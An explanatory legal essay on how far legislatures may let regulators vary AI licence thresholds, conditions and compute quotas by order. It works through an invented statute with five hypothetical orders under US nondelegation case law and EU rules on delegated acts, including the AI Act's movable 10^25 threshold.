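# Letting regulators change AI licence conditions and quotas by order: the legal limits of delegation and sub-delegation

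## Licences, thresholds, quotas and orders: the question and a worked example

Legislatures usually pass an Act containing the main terms of a regulatory scheme and leave a minister, commission or specialist regulator to fill in the details and change them later. Lawyers call this grant of power delegation. Food safety, aviation and electricity supply are all regulated this way. Courts limit delegation, some much more strictly than others, because a legislature that hands over too much power has in effect let somebody else make the law.

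Some lawmakers want companies to obtain government approval before they release the most capable AI models. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval for the deployment of advanced systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is some way from becoming law. As of 18 November, all the frontier AI bills before Congress were still proposals, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A law of this kind would contain numbers that go out of date quickly, so its drafters would want the regulator to be able to change them without a new Act. How much the law can let the regulator change depends on the country, the wording and who signs the order.

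### What a licence contains

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A licensing Act therefore prohibits an activity and sets out how to get permission for it. One American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment. Developers of smaller models would only have had to register and run benchmarks.

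A licence condition is a duty that a firm must meet to keep its licence, such as testing a model for hacking ability before release or reporting serious incidents within a set number of days. A firm that breaks a condition can lose the right to operate, while the usual penalty for breaking an ordinary rule is a fine.

A threshold is the level above which the law applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. A quota caps how much of an activity a firm may carry out in a period. The two are easy to confuse when both measure the same thing. In the scheme described below, the threshold applies to each model separately and determines whether its developer needs a licence, while the quota applies to the total a licensed firm trains in a year.

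### Why the law counts operations, and why the count goes stale

AI laws mostly sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Compute tracks capability fairly well, nobody can train a model without it, and only rich developers can afford it in bulk, so a compute threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Compute is especially convenient for a licensing law because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can reliably measure what a model can do until it exists, which is too late to require a licence to train it.

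The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls it the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and estimates that it is about five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The figure is a choice, and other proposals set different ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects the figures in proposals for international AI agreements. The three that set a level for licensing or monitoring put it at 10^22 or 10^25. Four proposals set a ceiling above which nobody may train, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

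A fixed compute threshold can cover ordinary models and miss capable ones. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, the largest runs grow 64-fold in three years, and models above a threshold that once marked the frontier become ordinary. Meanwhile, better algorithms have halved the compute needed to match a given model roughly every nine months. After three years of that, a developer could match an old 10^26 model with about 6 x 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an existing example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that reasons before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below 10^26. Models like it improve when they get more computing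 time while answering, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to that kind of compute.

In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that commercial machines overtook the threshold, the Clinton administration revised it repeatedly, and the metric itself eventually became meaningless, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years. Because the metric itself failed, a power to change only the number would not have been enough.

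### Who can change the number

Primary law is an Act that the legislature passes, and ordinarily only another Act can change it. A regulation, which American lawyers call a rule, is a general rule that a minister, commission or agency makes under an Act. An administrative order is a binding decision by an official or regulator, usually addressed to named persons. Usage varies, and in Britain many general rules are called "orders".

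A definition can be set partly by an Act and partly by regulation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure by regulation, with the old figure staying in force until the agency acted. The bill gave nobody the power to change the $100 million figure, so changing it would have taken a new Act.

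Speed is the reason to prefer the lower level, though regulations are not always quick to make. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, report agency estimates that a US rule takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in a year and a half. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accordingly argues for giving regulators power to revise thresholds quickly.

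Drafters have given regulators very different amounts of power to change thresholds and reporting conditions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, delegates less. Its definition starts at 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy may propose a new one by rule, but the new definition takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

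### Three questions that look like one

Suppose a regulator changes a threshold by order and a company sues. The company can challenge the order on three quite different grounds, which people debating AI regulation often confuse.

**Delegation** concerns whether the legislature may give this power away at all. The answer depends on the constitution, so even a clear Act can fail. If it does, the defect affects both the grant of power and every order made under it.

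On a question of scope, the court reads the Act to decide whether the legislature gave the regulator the power it used. In 2010 the US Department of Energy, which had authority to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not "small", so Congress had not authorised the department to regulate it. The association did not need to argue that Congress was barred from giving the department that power. The court sided with the department in 2011, under a rule of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. An agency that loses on scope loses that order, but the legislature can amend the Act to grant the power more clearly.

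**Sub-delegation** concerns whether the body that received the power may pass it on. Even if the power is valid and wide enough, a decision may be void because the wrong person took it. The regulator can then often retake the decision itself.

The answers affect one another, and the first two are in tension. Van Arsdale and Frazier say an agency's definition of "frontier AI" is likely to be challenged on the grounds that Congress never clearly authorised it, or that Congress authorised it with too little guidance. A drafter who worries about scope will use broad words such as "any" and "as it sees fit", and an opponent will quote those words to challenge the delegation.

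### The example Act

An invented statute makes it possible to hold the facts still while the legal system changes. The example Act has five sections.

1. Nobody may train or deploy a model above 10^26 training operations without a licence from the regulator.
2. The regulator may attach conditions to a licence.
3. Each licensee has a quota of 5 x 10^27 training operations a year.
4. The regulator "may by order vary any threshold, condition or quota".
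5. The regulator may authorise any person to exercise its functions.

The quota is generous. It would pay for fifty models at the threshold, or about 250 the size of GPT-4.

Section 4 is a variation power, which means it lets the regulator change a threshold, condition or quota that an Act, regulation or licence has already set. It specifies no purpose, upper or lower limit, time limit or procedure. The phrase "by order" leaves open whether the regulator must make a general rule or can write to one firm. Section 5 is similarly unrestricted. Varying the threshold is one of the regulator's functions, so on its face the regulator could authorise somebody else to do that too.

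None of the five sections sets out how to count operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the difficulties. Developers use one model to generate synthetic data for training another, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate the data belongs in the total. Training runs also crash and restart from an earlier point, and someone must decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Epoch AI notes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that regulatory frameworks often overlook methods such as synthetic data generation, although they can use significant compute. A regulator that changed the counting method would in effect move the threshold without changing the figure of 10^26, and whether section 4 covers that is a question of scope.

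### Five orders

The regulator now makes five orders.

| Order | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 | All developers |
| 2 | Lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 | All developers |
| 3 | Cuts one firm's quota from 5 x 10^27 to 10^27 | One licensee |
| 4 | Forbids deployment without a certificate from a named private evaluator | Licensees |
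| 5 | Sets every quota at zero for six months | All licensees |

Each order is best read against the Act as passed, as if the other four did not exist. (Orders 1 and 3 together would leave the firm with a licence to train that it could not use, because any run large enough to need the licence would exceed its whole year's quota.)

Order 1 mainly raises a question of scope. Conditions and quotas apply only to licensees, so the Act no longer covers a developer whose models all fall between the old threshold and the new one. In practice, the regulator has repealed part of section 1, and a court would have to decide whether the power to "vary" allows that. The order also raises a question of delegation, because it determines whom the Act covers. The firms it exempts have little reason to challenge it, so a case would more likely come from a rival or a campaign group.

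Order 2 relies much more heavily on the delegated power. A developer whose model was trained with 3 x 10^25 operations now needs a licence to deploy it, although the legislature considered the question and set a higher threshold. GPT-4, at roughly 2 x 10^25, would also come under the Act. The regulator has extended a prohibition to people the Act left alone, and the case for reading "vary" narrowly may be different when a change adds burdens than when it removes them.

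Order 3 raises a different scope problem. Section 3 gives every licensee the same quota, and section 4 lets the regulator vary "any" quota, which could mean the figure for all licensees or the quota of a single firm. The order cuts one firm's quota by four-fifths, perhaps after the firm has bought chips and planned its year around the original figure, and leaves its competitors' quotas unchanged.

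Order 4 raises sub-delegation most directly. If the evaluator refuses a certificate, the model cannot be released whatever the regulator thinks, so a private company can veto a public permission. The regulator would rely on the words "any person" in section 5. Much depends on whether the evaluator only supplies evidence or actually decides. Real drafters face this distinction too, because the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would license independent organisations to assess AI developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The order also raises the other two questions. If no earlier condition mentioned certificates, the regulator has arguably added a condition under section 4 when it could only vary one, though section 2 might still make this lawful. And a constitution may limit how much public power a legislature can let a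 private body exercise.

Order 5 looks the simplest because the regulator has only changed a number, setting the quota to zero. In effect it is a moratorium on training by every licensed firm. The moratorium is slightly uneven, because models already on the market stay there (section 3 caps only training) and unlicensed developers, who have no quota to lose, can go on training below 10^26. The scope question is whether a power to vary a quota includes a power to suspend all use of it. The delegation question is whether a legislature may let a regulator choose to stop an industry for half a year. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an Act that makes the equivalent choice itself, by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal body has set its rules, although the agency's progress would still determine when the pause ends. Order 5 raises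 a sub-delegation question only if somebody other than the regulator signed it.

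## How much Congress must decide: the intelligible principle test

A US company that wanted to overturn all five orders at once would challenge section 4 itself. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court holds that Congress may not pass it on, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. But the Court has long accepted that officials need some discretion to carry out a law, so Congress stays within the Constitution if it gives them an "intelligible principle", meaning guidance that they must follow and that a court can enforce.

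Precedent is against the company. The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws on this ground, both in 1935, as Judge Pan noted in *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) when she rejected a challenge to quotas on refrigerant gases. But section 4 gives less guidance than almost any law the Court has upheld, so the exact wording of each earlier law matters.

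### From tariffs to a sex-offender register

The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute about a power to vary tariffs. In the Tariff Act of 1922 Congress set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President raise or lower duties. Customs officers charged an importer six cents under a presidential proclamation, and the importer sued and lost in the Supreme Court. Congress had told the President to set duties that offset the difference between production costs at home and in competing countries. He had to investigate those costs first, and he could change a duty by no more than 50 per cent, so the rise from four cents to six was the largest allowed. Chief Justice Taft, for a unanimous Court, held that a President who applies a principle laid down by Congress is not making law. Section 4 also lets somebody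 change a number that Congress chose, but it states no aim, requires no investigation and sets no range.

The two laws that the Court struck down in 1935 were both parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed in 1933 to fight the Depression. Crude oil had fallen to ten cents a barrel, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, and the states could not reduce production by themselves. Congress let the President ban interstate shipment of oil produced above the quotas that states had set. He did so by executive order on 11 July 1933, as Chief Justice Hughes recounted in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. The Court struck the power down by eight votes to one because Congress had given no criterion for whether, when or how the President should use it, even though the states chose the quotas and he could only turn a federal ban on or off.

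The provision in *Schechter Poultry* was much broader. It let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for trade and industry across the country, guided only by general aims such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy. The Court thought this left him almost free to govern American business as he liked.

The Court has upheld every later statute challenged under this test. In *American Trucking* (2001) it upheld a power to set national air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". Congress had supplied no figures, but the Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary. Two other points in Justice Scalia's opinion matter for section 4. Congress must give more guidance when a power could affect the whole national economy than when it concerns a technical detail, such as which grain elevators count as "country" elevators. An agency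 also cannot save a defective statute by reading it narrowly, so the AI regulator could not fix section 4 by publishing a sensible policy on how it meant to use the power.

*Gundy* (2019) concerned a federal law on registering sex offenders. Congress let the Attorney General specify how the law applied to people convicted before it was passed, and the sentence granting this authority contained no standard. Four justices found a standard in the rest of the statute, its purpose and its history. They read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register all of these offenders as soon as feasible, which largely removed the constitutional objection. They called the test for a lawful delegation "not demanding". A fifth justice agreed only with the result, so the opinion did not have a majority.

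### A charge with no cap

The fullest recent account of the test is *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. The case concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Federal law has required telephone carriers to pay into it since 1996. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenues, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own revenue. The figure was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022.

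Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress can delegate taxation only if it fixes the rate or caps the total. Congress had instead told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" to support the programmes.

Justice Kagan, for the majority, refused to require a numerical limit. The Court had already twice rejected a special rule for taxes, once in the barium dioxide case. Requiring a number would also endanger other laws, including the one under which the Federal Reserve Board charges its regional banks for its running costs. Her most interesting objection was that a number may not limit anything. A law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass a numerical test, although the FCC could do almost anything under it, while a law with tight verbal limits and no figure would fail.

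Kagan then had to show that the statute's wording actually limited the FCC. Consumers' Research read "sufficient" as setting only a minimum, which would let the FCC collect as much as it liked above that amount. Kagan read it as setting a maximum too. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, the friend has not done what you asked. The FCC must therefore raise what the programmes cost and not much more.

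But a ceiling tied to a programme's cost is no real limit if the agency can make the programme as large as it wants. Kagan answered that Congress had also defined the programme and named its beneficiaries. The FCC may subsidise a service only if most residential customers already buy it, it can be made affordable, and it is essential to education, public health or public safety.

The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of services that the FCC must define periodically as technology advances. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that this let the FCC redefine it at will. Kagan thought that Congress had little choice, because a law that promised a landline in every home would have become obsolete. The FCC was allowed to change which services it funded because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. A compute threshold in an AI law also goes out of date,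 so this passage is good authority for letting a regulator move it, provided that Congress sets the reasons for moving it.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He also applied the intelligible principle test, but thought that it demands more when the power is greater and that few powers are greater than taxation. He knew of no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, and he doubted that a cap on the total would be enough. He argued that the other laws the majority feared for involve fees, which are limited because an agency may charge only for the cost a payer causes or the benefit it receives. He replied to the $5 trillion example that members of Congress would at least have to defend the figure to voters, and so would never pass it.

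Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. The statute requires the FCC to "consider" the criteria, and for nearly two decades the agency had read this to mean that a service need not meet all of them. His reading fits the plain words better, but the majority's is binding, so a service must now meet every criterion. Both sides also argued from how much the charge had grown. Gorsuch pointed out that it had risen from under 4 per cent of carriers' relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent, partly because that revenue had shrunk. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that after inflation the total had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion.

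Kagan's majority opinion declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" or "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because nobody had challenged them separately. The scheme's main criteria do not apply to these provisions. Gorsuch took the refusal to rule as a sign that the majority could not defend them. That may be wishful thinking, but Kagan's opinion relied mostly on the criteria, and section 4 has no such criteria.

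A compute quota is not a tax, so the dissenters' demand for a rate or cap would not apply directly to the example Act, but their wider point would. Gorsuch, citing *Schechter*, wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry. He would also like to replace the modern test.

### Who gets the refrigerant allowances

The case Judge Pan decided on 1 August 2025 is the closest US case to the example Act's quotas. It concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. In the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, Congress ordered an 85 per cent cut in their production and consumption by 2036. Nobody may produce or import them without allowances from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and firms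 can trade the allowances.

Congress decided the total itself. It gave the EPA a formula for the baseline, built mainly on average use from 2011 to 2013, and then a schedule:

| Period | Cap, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| From 2036 | 15% |

Congress was much less clear about each firm's share. Six kinds of user get priority, including "mission-critical military" users, and the EPA may add other essential ones, according to an earlier ruling by the D.C. Circuit (2023), the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. For everyone else, Congress told the EPA only to run the system "in accordance with this section". The agency divided the allowances by market share, using each firm's three best years between 2011 and 2019.

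A company trading as Choice Refrigerants argued that Congress had let the EPA give allowances to whomever it pleased. Pan and her two colleagues rejected this. They reasoned that Congress wanted existing producers and importers to cut back, and that basing their shares on past activity was the natural way to do it. Congress had also copied the scheme from an earlier programme that phased out ozone-destroying refrigerants, under which the EPA had allocated allowances by market share since 1992, so the court inferred that Congress expected the EPA to do the same again. The court also treated dividing a fixed total within one industry as a technical matter that needs little guidance. Choice objected that nothing would stop the EPA from dropping market share later. Pan answered that Choice could sue if that happened.

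The court was generous in finding a principle, because Congress never wrote "market share" into the 2020 Act and the judges took it from an agency regulation made under a different statute. Choice Refrigerants (2026) argued in its Supreme Court petition that the judges' attempt to salvage the law had made the constitutional violation worse, and asked the justices to reconsider the test if the law passed it. The justices declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, but the refusal does not mean the justices agree with it.

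The ruling helps the AI regulator less than it first seems to, because in the refrigerant law Congress fixed the total for every year and left the agency to divide it. Order 3, which cuts one firm's quota, somewhat resembles dividing a total. Order 5, which sets every quota at zero, is more like the EPA discarding the schedule, and the court never suggested that the agency could do that.

### The argument that section 4 is void

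A company would build its case in steps:

1. The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not transfer it.
2. Congress transfers that power if it lets an official control private conduct without giving a general policy to pursue and boundaries that a court can check.
3. The wider the power, the more guidance Congress must give.
4. Section 4 is wide. It covers who needs a licence, what licensees must do and how much they may train.
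5. Neither section 4 nor the rest of the Act contains a policy, a criterion, a fact to establish or a limit on the size of a change.
6. Section 4 is therefore void, and every order made under it falls.

The majority and the dissenters in the 2025 case agreed on the constitutional rule and on the sliding scale, so the regulator would have to dispute the description of section 4. It might argue that the power is narrow because a number of operations is a technical definition, like that of a country elevator, and concerns one industry. That argument works for a small adjustment to the threshold but not for the whole of section 4, because the same words support Order 5, which stops training at every licensed firm.

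*Panama Refining* is the company's best precedent. The President in that case could only impose or lift a ban on one product, whereas whoever holds the section 4 power can pick any number and change three different things. The Court struck down the President's power because Congress had given no reason for using it, and Congress has given none for using section 4.

If the company wins, the rest of the Act probably survives. A court that strikes down part of a statute keeps the remainder if it can still operate and Congress would have wanted it. Pan thought that the refrigerant ban would have to be struck down along with the power to allocate allowances, because without allowances nobody could lawfully produce refrigerants. In the example Act, by contrast, the licence requirement, conditions and quota all work without section 4. The threshold and the quota would keep their original figures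 until Congress passed another Act, which would suit a developer below the threshold but not one that had hoped for Order 1.

### Whether purpose and context can fill the gap

The regulator's strongest reply is that a court must read section 4 together with the rest of the Act. The sentence at issue in *Gundy* had no standard either, and the justices found one elsewhere in the statute. The regulator would argue that Congress plainly wanted to supervise the most capable systems, because it chose a threshold only the largest models reach, and that "vary" means keeping the threshold at the right level as technology changes. It could add that courts prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional.

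This argument is reasonable for the threshold, except that it doesn't settle which way the number should move. Suppose that the largest training runs keep growing while better algorithms let developers match older models with less compute. The regulator should raise the threshold, as in Order 1, if Congress wanted to license only frontier models, but lower it, as in Order 2, if Congress wanted to license every model as capable as those it first covered. The example Act supports both readings about equally, so a court could uphold opposite orders on the same facts. It could not tell whether the regulator had obeyed Congress, which is what the test is supposed to let courts do.

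The quotas are a worse problem because Congress might have capped annual training to reduce the danger from powerful models, save electricity, spread scarce chips around or stop a few firms getting too far ahead, and each purpose would justify different orders. The licence conditions have the same problem. The regulator also cannot borrow from an earlier scheme, as the EPA did, because Congress has never licensed AI models.

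Material outside the delegating provision might help the regulator. Pan relied partly on statements by two congressmen at a committee hearing, and a real licensing Act would come with hearings, reports and probably a section of findings. If those showed that Congress acted to protect national security, the regulator would have another argument. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in the Supreme Court's 2025 case and wrote a concurrence, thinks the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security cases, because the President has security powers of his own.

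On its text alone, though, section 4 should fail, at least for conditions and quotas. A court might still uphold it, because judges would be reluctant to end the Supreme Court's ninety-year run of upholding delegations. They could save section 4 by reading "vary" so narrowly that the regulator would get little of the power it wanted.

### One added sentence

Suppose Congress adds this to section 4: "An order under this section must set the threshold, condition or quota at the level requisite to protect the public from death or serious injury caused by AI models."

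The operative words come from the air quality law in *American Trucking*, so a court would already know how to read them. They supply a purpose, a floor and a ceiling, since "requisite" rules out orders that are too strict or too lax. The company's claim that Congress gave no criterion is now false. Its constitutional challenge very probably fails, because the same phrase was enough for air quality standards, which affect most of the economy.

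The dispute would then be about whether each order meets the criterion. The five fare quite differently:

- **Order 1** becomes hard to defend. The regulator must show that the public would be safe if models between 10^26 and 10^27 needed no licence, and the growth of training runs does not show that.
- **Order 2** is easier, because better algorithms let smaller training runs match models that once needed a licence. But the order would also cover models on the scale of GPT-4, which people have used since 2023, and the company would ask who had died.
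- **Order 3** needs evidence that this firm's training is more dangerous than its competitors'. A record of accidents might be enough, and a wish to help the competitors would not.
- **Order 4** may satisfy the criterion, because outside testing plausibly protects the public. The added words do not settle whether a private evaluator may have the last word, a separate matter on which the FCC won in 2025 because it kept the final decision for itself.
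- **Order 5** requires proof that nothing short of zero would do. After a serious accident that is possible, but as a general precaution it is weak.

The regulator can no longer raise the threshold to help domestic firms or cut quotas to save electricity, because Congress did not authorise orders for those reasons. A drafter who wanted to allow such orders would have to add those reasons to the statute.

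It would have been riskier for Congress to give a numerical range instead of the criterion. A power to choose any threshold "between 10^20 and 10^30" repeats the $5 trillion problem, since the regulator would still decide what it is trying to achieve. Adding a range to the criterion would make the power more like the 1922 tariff power and might persuade some of the dissenters.

Adding criteria does not remove every difficulty. Kavanaugh sees a separate problem if the regulator is an independent agency, whose heads the President cannot remove at will, because voters then have nobody to blame for its decisions. One solution he suggested was a stricter nondelegation rule for such agencies, perhaps requiring Congress to approve their rules before they take effect. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill already requires this approval for its definition of advanced AI, although there the Secretary of Energy,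 whom the President can dismiss, makes the proposal. Criteria also do not widen the word "vary", and under the major questions doctrine a court may still want clearer words before it lets an agency make a decision as large as Order 5.

### The argument that Congress cannot delegate at all

Some lawyers argue that Congress cannot delegate its lawmaking power at all, so a regulator's binding rule is void however much guidance Congress has given. They draw on the private law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent hired for her judgment may not hand the job to someone else without permission from the person she acts for, called the principal. On this argument, the American people are the principal and Congress is their agent. The people gave Congress the power to make laws, and the Constitution nowhere permits Congress to appoint a substitute. Lawyers often cite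 a Latin maxim for this, *delegata potestas non potest delegari*, meaning that nobody may delegate a delegated power.

The main reply is that Congress has not appointed a substitute. In a 1996 opinion that Kavanaugh quotes, Justice Scalia wrote that when Congress assigns a task to the executive, the executive acts "as the agent of the People" and not as the delegate of Congress. The people gave the President his own power to carry out the laws, which always involves some judgment. On this view, a regulator who moves a threshold in line with a statutory purpose is using executive power, not power handed over by Congress.

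Kavanaugh also relies on history. In 1790 the first Congress let officials license people to trade with Indian tribes, subject to whatever rules the President prescribed. That is quite close to a licensing Act whose conditions the executive can change. In 1794 Congress let the President impose embargoes when he thought public safety required them. Gorsuch answers that the early examples concern fields such as foreign affairs, military pensions and the post, where the executive had powers of its own or Congress was not really making law for private citizens. Trade with the tribes arguably belongs in the same group. Kavanaugh himself concedes that the early federal government regulated far less private conduct than it does now, so the history shows that delegation is old, but not that Congress has long delegated broad power over ordinary business.

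Agency law usually lets an agent leave routine details to others. Gorsuch accepts a constitutional equivalent, under which Congress sets the policy and officials find facts and fill in details. An AI law could meet that standard if Congress set the threshold at 10^26 and provided that it falls by a stated amount whenever a federal laboratory finds that algorithms have improved by a stated amount. The added sentence about protecting the public would be less secure, since deciding how much protection is enough looks like a policy decision.

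Scalia's reply also has a limit, because the regulator is executing the law only if Congress has given it a law to execute. Scalia accepted that responsibilities can become "so extensive and so unconstrained" that Congress has in effect delegated its own power. With the added sentence, the regulator can say that it is carrying out an instruction to protect the public, whereas under the original section 4 it would have to identify the instruction it was following.

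## Constitutions that reserve essential choices to the legislature

US courts ask whether Congress gave the regulator enough guidance. EU and German courts also ask whether the legislature handed over a choice that it must make itself, however good the guidance. The added sentence about protecting the public would very probably save section 4 in the United States, but it would help less in the EU or Germany. Irish courts apply a test closer to the American one. South Korea's test resembles Germany's, and South Korea already has an AI law in which the legislature left the compute threshold blank.

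### Delegated and implementing acts in the EU

The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, jointly make EU law. They can give the European Commission, the EU's executive, two kinds of power. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission may adopt delegated acts, which supplement legislation or change its wording. Under Article 291, it may adopt implementing acts, which apply legislation uniformly across the EU without changing it. Parliament and the Council supervise delegated acts, and committees of national officials supervise implementing acts.

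A power to replace 10^26 with another figure is a power to amend the text of an Act, so it falls under Article 290 TFEU. That article allows delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of legislation, and only by rules of general application. It also requires the legislation to define explicitly the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. A delegation can therefore fail because it is too vague or because it covers something essential, and more precise drafting would fix only the first problem.

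### What counts as essential

*Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, is the best guide to what "essential" means. The Schengen Borders Code requires border guards to watch the EU's external borders and apprehend people who cross illegally. It also allowed further surveillance measures, provided that they supplemented only its non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let guards stop, board, search and seize ships, and take the people on board to another country. They also covered rescues at sea and where to land the people rescued.

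The Court annulled the rules at Parliament's request. The judges reasoned that deciding what guards may do to a ship is a political choice for the legislature, because it means weighing conflicting interests and a given measure could be required, permitted or forbidden. They added that powers to detain people and seize vessels can interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature has to be involved. The Code contained no rules on enforcement measures, so the Council had made these choices on its own.

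The Court held that which elements are essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, and rejected the Council's argument that the legislature can decide this itself. An AI law therefore cannot make its threshold non-essential just by labelling it so or by including a clause that allows amendment. The Council also objected that Parliament had not used its power to veto the rules, but the Court let Parliament sue because that power does not replace judicial review.

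Parliament won, and the Court annulled all the patrol rules, but it kept them in force until new rules replaced them within a reasonable time, since a sudden gap would have disrupted operations. The Commission proposed a replacement seven months later. A company that persuaded the Court to annul an AI threshold might likewise have to obey it for some time after the judgment.

The case arose under a procedure that predates Article 290. The treaty now contains the same ban on delegating essential elements, so the reasoning should still apply.

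### The AI Act's movable threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) if a model poses "systemic risk", including duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

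That figure is a tenth of the one in the example Act, but crossing it does not make training unlawful, and the provider can argue that its model should not be in the class. Parliament and the Council defined the class by what a model can do, measured against the most advanced models, and used compute only as evidence. This probably makes the number much easier to delegate, because the Commission can update the evidence without changing what the legislature wanted to cover.

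Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when that is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This is a duty, although the Commission has to judge when a change has become necessary. Section 4 of the example Act contains neither a reason to act nor a target. The EU target also helps with the problem of direction in Orders 1 and 2. Since the class consists of models that match the best ones, the Commission has to work out how much compute it now takes to build such a model. Larger training runs raise that figure and better algorithms lower it, but a court could check the calculation.

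The power is loosely worded, because it covers "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" although only paragraph 2 contains a number. If the Commission relied on this wording to replace the capability test in paragraph 1, it would be redefining the class, and *Parliament v Council* would be a strong precedent against doing so.

The Commission has so far been slow to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher figure in July 2025 to lighten the burden on their own firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by the following April, even though tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months. The official text still had the old figure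 in late July. A regulator that has the power to change a threshold quickly is not obliged to do so unless the legislature sets a deadline.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the AI Act that month. It gives the Commission a new delegated power to limit some duties for high-risk AI systems where another EU product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must ensure that using this power does not reduce the AI Act's level of protection. A drafter worried about Order 1 could borrow this condition, because a regulator that had to preserve the existing level of protection could not raise the threshold merely to relieve firms.

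### The time limit and the veto

*Article 97* lets Parliament and the Council keep control of the power to change the threshold. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews for another five unless either body opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though delegated acts already in force remain in force.

A new threshold goes through these steps:

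1. The Commission consults experts from every member state.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either body has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Six months is a long delay when frontier training runs are growing so quickly, but passing a new Act would take much longer. In the EU a new threshold takes effect if lawmakers do nothing, whereas under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill it would not.

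Even if Parliament does not veto a new threshold set by the Commission, it could later argue in court that the threshold changed an essential element, much as it did with the patrol rules.

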